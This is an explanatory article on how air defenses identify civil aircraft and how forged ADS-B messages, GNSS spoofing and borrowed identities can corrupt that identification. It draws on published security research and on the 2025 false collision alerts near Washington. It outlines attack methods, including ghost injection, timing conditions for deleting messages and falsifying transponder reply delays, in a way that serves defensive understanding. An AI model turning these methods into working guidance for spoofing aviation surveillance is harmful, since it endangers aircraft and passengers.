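# False civil aircraft data in air-defense testing: forged ADS-B, satellite-navigation interference and borrowed identities

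## How does an air-defense system tell a civil aircraft from a military one?

Air defense means detecting aircraft and missiles, identifying them, and stopping those that threaten a defended area. Outside closed military airspace, much of what its radars pick up is civil traffic, so a crew has to separate the airliners from anything dangerous, sometimes within minutes. Much of the information they use comes from the airliners themselves, most of which broadcast their identity, position and velocity over a radio system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B). ADS-B messages are unencrypted and carry no proof of who sent them.

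That openness allows several kinds of false data. A transmitter on the ground can send messages for an aircraft that does not exist. A military aircraft can broadcast the identity of a civil one. Interference with satellite navigation can make an airliner broadcast a wrong position through no fault of its crew. Software now does part of the identifying in many air-defense systems, and in some it can also propose or begin an engagement, so it matters whether testers have ever fed it such data. Following one flight for which all the data are true shows what false data would disturb.

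### From echo to track

Suppose an airliner approaches a defended coast from the sea. Its operator has filed a flight plan, it is following an established air route, and all its equipment works.

An air-defense system first detects an aircraft as a radar echo. A primary radar sends out a pulse and times the reflection to measure the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The aircraft does not have to carry any equipment or send a reply. A steady series of echoes crossing the sea at 800 kilometers an hour is good evidence of a real aircraft, but the echoes do not identify it, and an ordinary surveillance radar gives little indication of its type.

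The US manual for countering air and missile threats, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, distinguishes detections from tracks. A detection is a radar return, which becomes a track only after a machine process or a human operator has evaluated it. The track is a digital record of one object. Air-defense units share it under a common designation and add to it whatever they later learn or guess about the aircraft.

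Secondary radar transmits an interrogation, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. These replies have come to contain more information over the decades, according to *Homeland Defense* (2018), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Mode 3/A, in use since 1963, returns a four-digit "squawk" code that a controller assigns for a single flight. Mode C adds the aircraft's altitude, measured by air pressure. Mode S, which dates from 1984, adds a 24-bit address that identifies the individual aircraft's transponder. Each state assigns these addresses to the aircraft on its register from about 16.8 million possible values, and an aircraft keeps its address until it changes registration.

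Secondary radar measures an aircraft's position from the delay and direction of the transponder's reply, but the squawk code, altitude and address are whatever the transponder sends. Multilateration also combines measurement with reported data. It locates the transmitter from differences in when the same signal reaches several receivers, regardless of what the message contains. GAO found that networks of hobbyists' receivers were already locating Mode S aircraft this way.

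### What an ADS-B message contains

ADS-B replaces the ground's measurement of an aircraft's position with the aircraft's own report. It is called "dependent" because the ground depends on the aircraft's navigation equipment for the position. In most aircraft, that equipment is a receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS. The transmitter sends the position without any interrogation, at least once a second in flight.

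The US rule *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, published in the eCFR (the government's online code of federal regulations), lists 19 elements that every aircraft must broadcast. No single transmission contains all 19, so receivers combine them using the 24-bit address included in each transmission.

| Elements | Where the value comes from |
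|---|---|
| 24-bit address | The state of registration assigns it; an installer stores it in the equipment |
| Aircraft identification, such as a flight number | The pilot enters it, to match the flight plan or the name used on the radio |
| Squawk code | A controller assigns it and the pilot enters it |
| Emergency, radio failure or unlawful interference | The pilot enters it |
| "IDENT" signal | The pilot triggers it, normally when a controller asks |
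| Latitude and longitude; velocity; altitude by geometry | The onboard position source, usually a GNSS receiver |
| Altitude by air pressure | A pressure sensor on board |
| Accuracy of position; accuracy of velocity; integrity of position | Estimates from the onboard navigation equipment |
| Source integrity level; system design assurance | Ratings of the installed equipment |
| Length and width; category of aircraft; ability to receive ADS-B | Settings made at installation |
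| Collision-avoidance system present; avoidance advice in effect | The installation settings and the collision-avoidance computer |

Five of these elements describe the quality of the rest. The rule requires a position accuracy better than 0.05 nautical miles (about 93 meters). It also requires a containment radius under 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 meters), with a probability of no more than one in ten million that the reported position is off by more than that radius. These elements indicate how well the equipment on board should be working, but they don't protect against forgery, because they are sent in the same unprotected messages as the position and a forger can fill them in like any other field.

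A mismatch in an aircraft's broadcast data is, on its own, weak evidence of intent to deceive, because even genuine messages do not match the radar exactly and some aircraft broadcast errors. US federal regulations (eCFR) allow up to two seconds between measuring a position and transmitting it, and the aircraft may leave up to 0.6 seconds of that delay uncorrected. An airliner at 250 meters a second covers 150 meters in 0.6 seconds. The FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, issues performance reports that show the 24-bit address an aircraft transmitted beside the one assigned to it, and its guide to these reports includes an aircraft whose two transmitters sent different size codes.

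Security researchers know that the most common aircraft surveillance technologies do not authenticate their messages, but this is less well known among the people who use them. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communication Security* (Strohmeier, Schäfer and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 242 aviation experts and found that a majority believed the messages were authenticated. The paper explains that civil aviation took these systems over from the military when only a state could afford the equipment to interfere with them. Cheap programmable radios have since removed that protection.

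### Why a missing IFF reply does not prove hostility

The defense also interrogates the approaching airliner using identification friend or foe (IFF). IFF resembles secondary radar and partly overlaps with it, but its military modes are encrypted, so the airliner cannot answer them. The current standard of the United States and its NATO allies is Mode 5. *Joint team working to prevent friendly fire accidents*, from the US Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), explains that a Mode 5 interrogator sends a secure signal that only suitably equipped platforms can decode. A valid reply identifies a friend. According to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, Mode 5 identifies only friendly platforms that carry a transponder for it, and distinguishing enemy from neutral aircraft requires other techniques.

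An airliner carries no Mode 5 transponder, so it stays silent. So does an enemy bomber. A little probability makes the point exact. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how well each predicts the evidence:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence | hostile) / P(silence | civil)

Both probabilities are practically 1, so their ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. An officer who thought a track was ten times more likely to be an airliner than an attacker should still think so after the failed interrogation. The lack of a reply only makes it less likely that the track is a friendly military aircraft.

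A missing reply does not rule out a friendly military aircraft. Battle damage, failed equipment and lost or wrong encryption keys can all prevent a reply, according to the military-history wiki on Fandom (a weak source, though nothing in its list is contentious). Pilots also sometimes switch their transponders off to keep radio silence, as Breaking Defense (2020) reported. The Air, Land, Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002) already had commanders plan for the disruption of Mode 4, the predecessor of Mode 5.

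For these reasons *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study of friendly fire by the US Office of Technology Assessment, concluded that a missing reply would probably not justify firing. Breaking Defense quoted Beissner as saying that an F-15 pilot needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" to engage a target. IFF can establish only the first of these conditions.

Positively identifying an aircraft as hostile requires other evidence. Long-range surveillance can sometimes track an aircraft from takeoff at an enemy airfield, which *Who Goes There* treats as strong evidence of its identity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also list visual recognition, electronic support (listening to the aircraft's own radars and radios) and non-cooperative target recognition, which infers the type of aircraft from signals such as its radar echo. These methods are valuable here because none relies on what the aircraft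 reports about itself.

The same list of "positive" methods, however, includes IFF modes 1 to 5 without distinguishing between them, and officials of the Defense Department and the FAA told GAO that military Mode 3 and civil Mode A are the same unencrypted four-digit code. The evidence that counts as "positive identification" therefore varies widely in strength. An airliner has no equivalent of Mode 5 and cannot transmit anything that would prove it is civil.

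### Flight plan, route and behavior

The defense can check whether the track fits the airliner it appears to be. The operator's flight plan gives the identification, route and expected times. If an aircraft with that identification appears on that route at about the expected time, it is much more likely to be the scheduled flight. Radar can also show whether the aircraft is holding a steady cruising height, flying at airliner speed and not turning toward the defended area.

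The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this kind of reasoning procedural identification. It separates users of the airspace by geography, altitude, heading, time and maneuver. Defenders assume an aircraft is friendly as long as it follows the rules. They may assume it is hostile if it breaks them and nothing else positively identifies it.

Procedural identification fails in a different way from ADS-B. Primary radar measures the aircraft's height, speed and route, which a forged message cannot alter. But any pilot with a capable aircraft can fly along an airway at an airliner's speed, and airline timetables are public, so classifying an aircraft as civil on this evidence assumes that nobody is imitating an airliner. An innocent aircraft can also break the rules because of a storm, an emergency or faulty navigation.

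By now the airliner has a radar echo at the position given in its ADS-B messages, a transponder reply with the expected code, a matching flight plan and unremarkable behavior. The operator or the software labels it neutral.

### The identity labels

The labels are standard ones. The US Department of Defense defines them in edition D of its symbology standard, MIL-STD-2525, largely in wording that it took from a NATO agreement. (Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022), edition E, has since replaced it.)

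| Label | Meaning in edition D |
|---|---|
| Pending | The identification process has not yet begun for this track |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but not identified it |
| Assumed friend | Characteristics, behavior or origin lead the defense to assume a friend |
| Friend | The track belongs to a declared, presumed or recognized friendly nation or group |
| Neutral | Characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality indicate that it neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
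| Suspect | Characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality make it potentially hostile |
| Hostile | Characteristics, behavior or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces |

These labels record which side an aircraft is on, and none of them means "civil". A civil identity counts as evidence for "neutral" or, for an airliner of one's own country, perhaps for one of the friendly labels. The Department of Defense states that a hostile designation "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage".

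The standard also defines a "zombie" as a suspect air track that conforms to air traffic control rules or follows a recognized traffic pattern. The idea of an attacker in civil traffic is therefore old enough to have its own code word, but the definition does not include a way to tell a zombie from an airliner.

How much a label matters depends on the orders in force. Under "weapons hold" a unit fires only in self-defense or on a direct order, and under "weapons tight" it fires only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything not identified as friendly, so an aircraft that remains unidentified may be fired on. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the identification procedure as a logic tree, called the identification matrix, for sorting a track into a category and following it while it stays in the area.

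### What software does and where a person can intervene

Software has to decide whether a radar echo, a transponder reply and an ADS-B message belong to the same aircraft, a task called correlation. A common method is to predict where a tracked aircraft should be at the time of the message, measure the distance from there to the reported position, and divide it by the combined uncertainty of the two positions. If the result is below a set threshold, the software assigns the message to that aircraft's track. The threshold has to be loose enough to allow for ordinary delay and error, so the software will sometimes assign a message to the wrong track, especially when aircraft fly close together.

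Such errors can persist because the label is attached to the track, not the aircraft. If a fighter and an airliner pass too close together for the radar to separate them, the software may assign each track to the wrong aircraft when they part. The evidence gathered on the fighter is then attributed to the airliner. An operator who does not know that the tracks were ambiguous has no reason to doubt the label.

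GAO reported in 2018 that the FAA was supplying ADS-B information to ten Defense Department sites and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches over North American airspace. FAA officials told GAO that they validated the data against radar. NORAD still relied on the FAA's radars for aircraft whose ADS-B was off, broken or jammed. These arrangements do not show how any particular weapon system weighs ADS-B against its other evidence, and the Joint Chiefs do not name ADS-B in their list of positive identification methods.

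After correlation, software can propose an identity or assign one itself. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, aircraft carriers, ships with the Aegis combat system and Patriot missile batteries have an automatic identification function. They write that using it, with "no man in the loop", can reduce the workload and make identification timelier in a saturated battle, but they warn of friendly fire, the engagement of civilians and "inadvertent protection for the enemy". Their doctrine also allows a track's identity to extend to others in formation with it, which they call "guilt by association".

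The system usually ranks threats next. A typical program assesses how soon each track could reach something worth defending and matches the most urgent tracks with available weapons. At the next level of automation, the software recommends an engagement and waits for an operator's consent. In the most automated modes, which exist chiefly for missile attacks that leave only seconds to respond, the software starts the engagement on criteria that people set beforehand, and the operator can only veto it.

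US doctrine divides the human side into three authorities:

- Identification authority is the power to label a track. Commanders normally delegate its execution to the tactical level.
- Commit authority permits preparation, such as sending a fighter toward the aircraft or having a missile unit track it. It does not permit firing.
- Engagement authority permits the decision to fire. That decision remains separate even where one unit holds both this authority and commit authority.

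A person can therefore correct a label, refuse to commit or withhold fire, and the Joint Chiefs ask units to resolve as many ambiguities about tracks and identities as time allows before they engage. How much protection this gives depends on whether the officer can check the label against another source, such as a separate radar picture, a telephone line to air traffic control or a fighter pilot who can see the target. An officer who has only the symbol on the screen has no independent way to check the software's conclusion. The Joint Chiefs also caution that data links and displays differ, so participants may not receive the same identity information about one aircraft.

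### Three cases of false civil data, and two errors

The system labeled the airliner as civil because independent measurements agreed with the aircraft's own reports. False civil data can break that agreement or fake it, and forged ADS-B, satellite-navigation interference and borrowed identities each do so in a different way.

A ghost aircraft exists only in forged messages, so a primary radar that covers the area should detect no echo at the reported position. Sending these forged messages is called ADS-B spoofing.

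An aircraft with a false civil identity is a real military aircraft broadcasting an identity it has no right to use. It may report its position accurately, in which case radar, multilateration and ADS-B will agree on where it is, but their agreement does not show whose aircraft it is.

A corrupted civil report comes from a real civil aircraft that broadcasts a wrong position or identity without its crew intending to. The cause may be a badly configured transponder or GNSS spoofing, in which counterfeit satellite signals make the aircraft's receiver compute a false position. The aircraft still produces a radar echo, but the echo may be some distance from the reported position. An air-defense system could then mistake the report for a ghost and the echo for an unidentified aircraft that isn't broadcasting.

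An air-defense crew can err by engaging a civil aircraft or by letting a disguised attacker pass. With the same sensors, a rule change that makes one error rarer tends to make the other more common. Sparing every track with a plausible civil identity lets through any attacker who acquires one, while distrusting every discrepancy endangers airliners whose equipment is faulty or suffering interference. The Joint Chiefs of Staff leave the balance to the commander and allow it to shift with the situation. In a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, they accept that the commander may have to act on lower-confidence identification of hostile aircraft, at a higher risk of friendly fire, so that fewer attackers ("leakers") get through.

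## What have researchers shown about forging ADS-B messages?

A radio transmitter and a correctly formatted message are enough to create a ghost aircraft. In 2012 and 2013, researchers in the United States, Canada and Europe built equipment that could produce such messages, and the press reported the results as a threat to air traffic control. But the experiments used hobbyist or off-the-shelf receivers, and in one case the researchers never sent a signal.

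### Why a receiver accepts a false message

An airliner's ADS-B message is 112 bits long. The first 88 bits hold the content, such as the 24-bit address and the position, and the last 24 are a check on the rest. To produce the check, the sender treats the content as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number given in the technical standard, and keeps the remainder (the division uses a special arithmetic without carrying):

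check = remainder of (content × 2²⁴) ÷ published divisor

The receiver repeats the division. If radio noise has flipped some bits, the remainder will almost certainly be wrong, and the receiver can repair the message or throw it away.

Nothing in this calculation is secret, so a forger can write a false position and then work out the matching remainder. Domenic Magazu, a US Air Force captain, had his software do this for a master's thesis, *Exploiting the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast System via False Target Injection* (Magazu, 2012). The false message passes the check because the check tests only whether the bits arrived as the sender sent them.

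*Ghost in the Air(Traffic)*, a 2012 paper by Costin and Francillon, lists authentication codes among the protections that civil ADS-B lacks. Such a code is calculated with a secret key, so someone without the key could not produce a valid one. ADS-B also has no defense against replay, so a receiver will accept a genuine message that someone recorded earlier and sent again. Costin and Francillon found that pilots were already typing jokes and political slogans into the identification field, and receivers passed these on like any flight number.

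### The kinds of attack

*Experimental Analysis of Attacks on Next Generation Air Traffic Communication* (Schäfer, Lenders and Martinovic, 2013) divides the possible attacks into three operations with quite different effects: injecting messages, deleting them and modifying them in transit.

| Attack | What the forger does | What a display fed only by ADS-B shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost aircraft | Injects messages for an aircraft that does not exist | One extra aircraft |
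| Ghost flooding | Injects many ghosts at once | A crowd in which the real aircraft are hard to find |
| Altered path | Replaces a real aircraft's positions with slightly different ones | A real aircraft in the wrong place |
| False alarm | Changes a real aircraft's emergency field | An airliner that appears to report a hijacking or other emergency |
| Disappearance | Deletes one aircraft's messages | A gap where that aircraft should be |
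| Jamming | Covers the whole channel with noise | An empty screen |

Creating a ghost aircraft requires only injection, the easiest of the three. To move or hide a real aircraft, the forger must also stop its genuine messages from reaching the receiver. Otherwise the receiver gets both versions, and the contradiction may reveal the forgery.

Schäfer and colleagues also describe spoofing the 24-bit address so that an intruder appears under a friendly aircraft's identity. If radar then detects the intruder, people have less reason for alarm because it appears friendly. This attack is similar to a military aircraft using a false civil identity.

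### The demonstrations of 2012 and 2013

The aviation news service AIN reports in *ADS-B Is Insecure and Easily Spoofed, Say Hackers* that an FAA employee, Ron Jones, raised the possibility of fake targets before the experiments, in a paper dated a week after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2011 the Air Force researcher Donald McCallie and his co-authors still rated the difficulty of injecting a ghost aircraft at a ground station as medium to high. Costin and Francillon argued that their own work reduced this to low to medium.

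Magazu finished his thesis in March 2012. With little or no background in radio or signal processing, he built a transmitter in about six months for less than $5,000. It used a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio that transmits signals generated by a computer. He tested it at low power on a nearby commercial ADS-B receiver. In one test he put ten false aircraft on the receiver's screen. In others he placed two false aircraft 15 to 20 nautical miles behind a real one and moved a single false aircraft more than 50 nautical miles across the map.

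Magazu also rebroadcast a real aircraft's address with a false altitude and position. The screen showed the aircraft drop from 33,000 to 10,000 feet and jump to the false position, then return when he switched the transmitter off. The true position disappeared while he was transmitting, which he attributes to his transmitter being so close that it swamped the receiver. He expected a real ground station or aircraft to display both positions. His system did not send velocity messages, so the screen showed a speed of zero for false aircraft that were visibly moving. He did not test the system on cockpit equipment or at an ADS-B ground station.

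Andrei Costin and Aurélien Francillon, at the French research institute EURECOM, sent their signals by cable from a software-defined radio to a hobbyist receiver, through an attenuator that weakened the signal. They describe replaying recorded messages and sending new ones under a false identity, and they used the receiver to confirm that the messages got through. They say that adding an amplifier and an antenna would have been enough to do the same by radio. That is plausible for the same receiver at short range, but the cable test did not include the effects of distance, obstacles or competing traffic. They left testing certified aviation equipment to future work.

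Brad Haines, a Canadian security consultant, and his partner Nick Foster got much of the publicity that summer. Haines presented their research as a work in progress in *Hacker + Airplanes = No Good Can Come Of This* (2012), a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference. They had connected a radio to FlightGear, a free flight simulator, so that an aircraft flown in the simulator would generate ADS-B messages. FLYING described a video that mixed this simulated aircraft with real traffic near San Francisco. But they never broadcast the signal, according to WGBH's *Could the New Air Traffic Control System Be Hacked* (2012), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR. Haines told NPR that controllers would be lost if he injected 50 extra flights onto their screens, though he had not tried this on a controller's system.

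Schäfer and colleagues ran the most careful experiment. They fed forged messages by cable into a commercial receiver that was also picking up live traffic through an antenna. A one-way isolator kept the forged signal from reaching the antenna, and a second radio monitored for leaks and would have stopped the attack immediately if it had detected one. The forged messages therefore had to compete with real aircraft signals and noise, unlike those in Costin and Francillon's cable test.

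A ghost crossed the screen at about 16,400 feet and 400 knots, and only its deliberately silly address, C0FFEE, set it apart from the real aircraft. With 100 ghosts flying back and forth, a viewer could no longer tell quickly which aircraft were real, and the display software froze for several minutes. Schäfer and colleagues also calculated how many ghosts the radio channel could hold. Each message lasts 120 microseconds and each ghost sent an average of 4.2 messages a second, so

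maximum number of ghosts = 1 second ÷ (4.2 × 120 microseconds) ≈ 1,984

Real traffic uses the same channel, so the practical limit would be lower, but still far more aircraft than anyone could sort by eye.

Schäfer and colleagues then altered a real aircraft's path by blocking all the genuine messages and retransmitting them with only that aircraft's positions changed. The shift began gradually, and the screen looked normal throughout. This is stronger evidence than Magazu's jumping aircraft that a forger can move a real airliner on a display, provided the display has no other source of data. They say they considered only ADS-B, partly because the authorities keep the workings of their combined surveillance systems secret. They concluded that safety-critical air traffic decisions should not rely on ADS-B alone.

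### Where the forger has to be, and how fast

A forger who only injects messages can do so from almost anywhere within radio range. An ordinary ADS-B antenna receives signals from all directions, and the receiver takes the aircraft's position from the message, so the signal's direction doesn't matter. Even a rotating directional antenna picks up some signal from the sides.

Deleting one aircraft's messages while leaving the others intact is harder, because the forger has to recognize a message and interfere with it before it ends. The interference also has to travel by way of the forger, which usually takes longer than the direct path from the aircraft to the ground station. It arrives in time only if

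time to recognize the message + reaction time + extra travel time < length of the message

with a small margin, since the interference must spoil enough bits to defeat the receiver's error correction. A radio wave covers only about 36 kilometers in the 120 microseconds that a message lasts, so distance matters.

Schäfer and colleagues calculated that a forger within about 10 kilometers of a ground station could delete a chosen aircraft's messages wherever the aircraft was. At greater distances, the attack works only for some alignments of aircraft, forger and station, but the most favorable ones extend its range beyond 100 kilometers. The team calculated these distances for equipment that reacts instantly. Separate research had shown that affordable radios could react within a few microseconds, a delay that would shorten these distances somewhat. The team did not test selective deletion,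 because they blocked all messages in the altered-path experiment.

Modifying a message in transit requires even more precise timing, because the forged bits must overpower the right part of the original. The forger can estimate the travel times, though, from the position the aircraft broadcasts.

### The FAA's reply

The FAA at first said only, in a short public statement, that it had identified and mitigated the risks but that the details were too sensitive to publish. A spokeswoman then told AIN that the agency could validate the data on a controller's screen "so that spoofed targets are filtered out".

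FAA officials gave NPR more detail in August 2012, as WGBH reported. They described three automatic checks:

- The system compares ADS-B reports with radar.
- It checks that the right ground stations are receiving the message. If a station in California picks up an aircraft that claims to be over Montana, the system rejects the report.
- It uses multilateration to work out where the signal came from, if enough stations receive it.

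The FAA was building a network of more than 700 ADS-B receivers and planned to keep hundreds of radars. *Plane & Pilot*, a magazine for private pilots, sided with the agency in *No Ghosts In The Air…No Privacy, Either!*. The article said that air traffic computers also check whether a target moves like an aircraft. It argued that outside radar coverage, a signal received by only one ground station would be bogus, except at the lowest altitudes, where a real aircraft may be within range of only one station.

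The FAA's reply is consistent with the experiments, because the researchers fooled receivers that had no other data to compare with ADS-B, while the FAA described a system that does. It was unclear how well the system's checks worked, since the agency had not released the data from its own security test. Foster welcomed the use of multilateration but wondered whether someone could still fool the system at its edges, and he asked the FAA to let outsiders try. Officials also said that they had never recorded a ghost over the United States, which is somewhat reassuring, but they would not have identified a ghost that passed every check.

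Haines objected that an aircraft can also receive ADS-B directly from other aircraft, and its receiver cannot run the ground network's checks. He accepted that multilateration could protect the traffic picture the FAA sends to pilots, but said it could not protect these direct messages.

The experiments of 2012 and 2013 publicly demonstrated that forged messages could fool a commercial receiver. They did not demonstrate the same for an air-traffic display or an air-defense system. To appear on a controller's display in the United States, a false aircraft would also have to pass the comparison with radar and the checks on where its signal came from. None of these researchers attempted that on a working system.

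None of these studies tested an air-defense system, where a forged message faces different obstacles. Military software may receive ADS-B data directly from its own receivers or from a civil authority that has already filtered it. The software may drop a report that matches no radar echo, or keep it as a separate track. A forged message affects the defense only if it changes a track or an identity that the crew or the software then uses, and its appearance on a hobbyist's screen does not establish that it would.

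### False collision alerts near Washington

On March 1, 2025, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is certified equipment, warned pilots of airliners in service about aircraft that were not there. The false signals were transponder replies, not ADS-B messages. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and times their replies to measure how far away the aircraft are. If another aircraft comes dangerously close, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots must follow even if a controller has told them otherwise.

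*Unknown Target*, a paper by Longo, Ratto and colleagues for the February 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, reconstructs the events from public air traffic radio recordings and ADS-B data. For just over three hours, aircraft approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received collision alerts. Eight of them received orders to maneuver, and three broke off their landings. When the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, gives such an order, it also broadcasts details of the threat, and the researchers collected 110 of these messages. In 106 of them, the intruder's pressure altitude was 2,300 feet. Half of the usable distance readings were 370 meters or less. The pilots saw no intruder, although the weather was good enough for some of them to land by sight, and controllers knew of no traffic there.

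The researchers ruled out faulty equipment because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, all behaved alike. They then drew a circle around each airliner, with the reported distance to the intruder as its radius. If one stationary transponder had been answering normally, the circles would have met at its location, but they did not. Either the intruder had flown alongside each airliner in turn, unseen, or the distances were false. A fast drone could in theory have flown alongside them, but the researchers thought this unlikely, partly because the altitude was constant. They concluded that a transmitter on the ground had been faking its distance.

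TCAS calculates distance from the delay of the reply:

distance = ½ × speed of light × (measured delay − standard processing time)

A reply that leaves one microsecond too early makes the aircraft appear 150 meters closer. Longo and colleagues proposed that the transmitter had exploited Mode C, whose replies contain no aircraft address. They calculated that the most aggressive version of the technique could shorten the apparent distance by more than 3.5 kilometers. In the laboratory, they built the version that best fitted the incident. It answered all 3,022 Mode C interrogations they sent, and on average its replies made it appear about 1.9 kilometers closer than it was.

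The researchers ran this test inside a shielded enclosure because the law forbids such transmissions in the open. A certified avionics tester confirmed that the replies had the right format, but they failed its power test because the setup lacked an amplifier. The interrogations came from a laboratory radio, and the experiment included no TCAS unit. The test therefore showed that replies could be early enough to falsify the distance, but it did not show that this technique had caused the alerts at Washington.

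Secondary radar on the ground uses the same calculation, so a reply sent too early could falsify its distance as well.

Longo and colleagues' software estimated the transmitter's most likely location as about 890 meters from the center of P-56B, a restricted area near the approach path. They give the area a likelihood of 94.1 percent relative to the most probable location, which does not mean a 94.1 percent chance that the transmitter was there. They also report narrowing the search to about 4.3 square kilometers after two aircraft encounters, but the confidence level for that region is only 33 percent. The method assumes a single stationary transmitter. In simulations with a moving one, it usually returned a much larger area, so the small area found at Washington offers some support for the assumption.

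Officials attributed the false alerts to a counter-drone system rather than a cyberattack. In an April 14 letter to the responsible cabinet secretaries, two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, wrote that the FAA's analysis of the radio spectrum had traced the alerts to a system that the US Secret Service had activated at a nearby military site. The letter alleges that the Secret Service operated it outside the limits agreed with the FAA and without giving notice.

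At a Senate hearing in March, Senator Ted Cruz blamed the alerts on counter-drone testing by the Secret Service and the Navy in the frequency band that TCAS uses. Asked whether that account was accurate, the FAA's acting head answered, "Yes, sir, that is correct," FlightGlobal reported. Cruz said the agencies had caused the alerts "inadvertently", according to Fortune (2025).

The Secret Service denied it, telling the magazine FLYING for *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025) that the agency "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area that day. Larsen and Thompson had asked whether the activation was a test or a response to a suspected drone. The denial covers only testing, so the two accounts may conflict less directly than they seem to. When Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board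 had published an official explanation.

The evidence for a ground transmitter is fairly strong, since both the flight data and the FAA's reported analysis point to one, but the evidence for an attack is much weaker. Random noise would be unlikely to produce the same altitude more than a hundred times, which suggests that the transmitter was sending structured signals. A counter-drone system might send such signals deliberately, to make drones turn away from nonexistent traffic, or as a side effect of its other transmissions. Longo and colleagues raise the possibility that it was deliberate. They write of "compelling evidence" for an in-flight cyberattack but concede that locating a transmitter does not establish who was responsible. A record of what the counter-drone system transmitted that morning would do more to settle the question than further analysis of the alerts.

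## How does satellite-navigation interference falsify an airliner's reported position, and how often?

When counterfeit satellite signals cause an airliner's GPS receiver to calculate a wrong position, the transponder sends that position in a genuine ADS-B message. Armed forces interfere with satellite navigation mainly to throw drones and missiles off course, but airliners within radio range receive the same signals.

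### From the satellite signal to the ADS-B message

A GPS receiver finds its position by timing the signals from several satellites whose orbits it knows. Its own clock is never exactly right, so every measurement contains the same unknown error:

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error

The receiver solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. A signal that arrives one microsecond late adds about 300 meters to the measured distance.

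Satellite signals reach the Earth weaker than the background radio noise, and civil GPS signals carry no proof of their origin. *Navigating Turbulence* (Felux, Lenders and colleagues, 2025), a study of interference in conflict zones, attributes satellite navigation's vulnerability to this combination. Jamming drowns the signals in noise, and the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with stronger imitations. If the imitations agree with one another, the receiver calculates its position and time as usual, but gets the values that the transmitter's operator has chosen.

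Their height makes airliners especially exposed. These radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a transmitter on the ground reaches an aircraft only as far as the horizon:

horizon distance in kilometers ≈ 4.1 × √(height of the aircraft in meters)

For an airliner at 11,000 meters, the radio horizon is about 430 kilometers away. People on the ground much closer to the transmitter may notice nothing. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, a Stanford University study by Lo, Liu and colleagues, found that jamming affected aircraft up to about 250 kilometers from Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. The study's monitoring receiver at sea level in the Polish port of Gdynia, only 90 kilometers away across the water, picked up the interference only occasionally, when atmospheric conditions carried the signals beyond the horizon.

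On most passenger jets, the flight computer combines GPS with inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's movements from a known starting point, and with radio beacons on the ground. If the GPS position suddenly jumps, it no longer matches the other sources. Felux and colleagues write that most passenger aircraft have proved effective at detecting spoofing and excluding GPS from their own navigation. Smaller aircraft often have fewer other sources to compare with GPS.

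According to Felux and colleagues, most aircraft broadcast the GPS position alone in their ADS-B messages, without combining it with data from the inertial sensors. The pilots may therefore see the correct position on their map and fly the correct route while the transponder broadcasts a wrong position twice a second. Asking the crew for their position could reveal the error, but the message contains nothing that would prompt a controller or an air-defense operator to ask.

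Spoofing corrupts only the values that come from GPS. A spoofed airliner therefore tends to report the correct identity and pressure-sensor altitude but the wrong position. The altitude calculated from GPS can also be wrong, as it was on a Mongolian Airlines Boeing 787 whose reported position jumped to the Russian city of Smolensk on December 25, 2023.

### How jamming and spoofing affect the quality values

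Two of the quality values in an ADS-B message describe the reported position. The Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) represents a containment radius, which the position error should almost never exceed. The Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) represents a smaller radius, which the error should stay within about 95 percent of the time. A higher value of either category means a smaller radius.

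NIC runs from 0 to 11. According to EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, 11 means the aircraft is within 7.5 meters of the reported position, while 0 means an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles. EASA treats 7 as the border between good and bad. A NIC of 7 corresponds to the containment radius of 0.2 nautical miles that the US rule requires.

Jamming usually shows up in these values. As the receiver loses satellites, the NIC often falls from above 6 to 0, or the aircraft stops sending a position. The recipient can tell that something is wrong, though the cause could also be a faulty receiver. The crew normally notices too, because their instruments show the loss of GPS.

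Spoofing may give no such warning, because the receiver estimates the quality of its position from the same signals that the spoofer has replaced. A standard integrity check calculates the position from different subsets of satellites and looks for a satellite that disagrees with the others. With six or more satellites, the receiver can identify a single faulty satellite and exclude it. But if counterfeits have replaced all the signals and agree with one another, the check finds no error, and the receiver can assign a high NIC to a position hundreds of kilometers from the aircraft.

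Jamming and spoofing often occur together, which makes some spoofing easier to notice. On March 9, 2025, a small Embraer jet flying past Kaliningrad lost its position, reported false positions inside the exclave, lost those too, and then recovered its true position. Jamming had probably made the receiver lose the real satellite signals before it locked onto the counterfeit ones. Lo and colleagues could follow part of the jet's real path through multilateration because its transponder was still transmitting. The jet had changed direction slightly during the gap, so a straight line between its last good position and the next one would have put it in the wrong place.

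### Errors that persist after the aircraft leaves

False position data can persist after an aircraft leaves the area of interference. A receiver uses stored time and orbit data to find the satellites again, so false values can delay its recovery. Spoofed positions can also corrupt the flight computer's combined position if the computer does not reject them in time. Felux and colleagues report that some avionics seem unable to recover without a restart.

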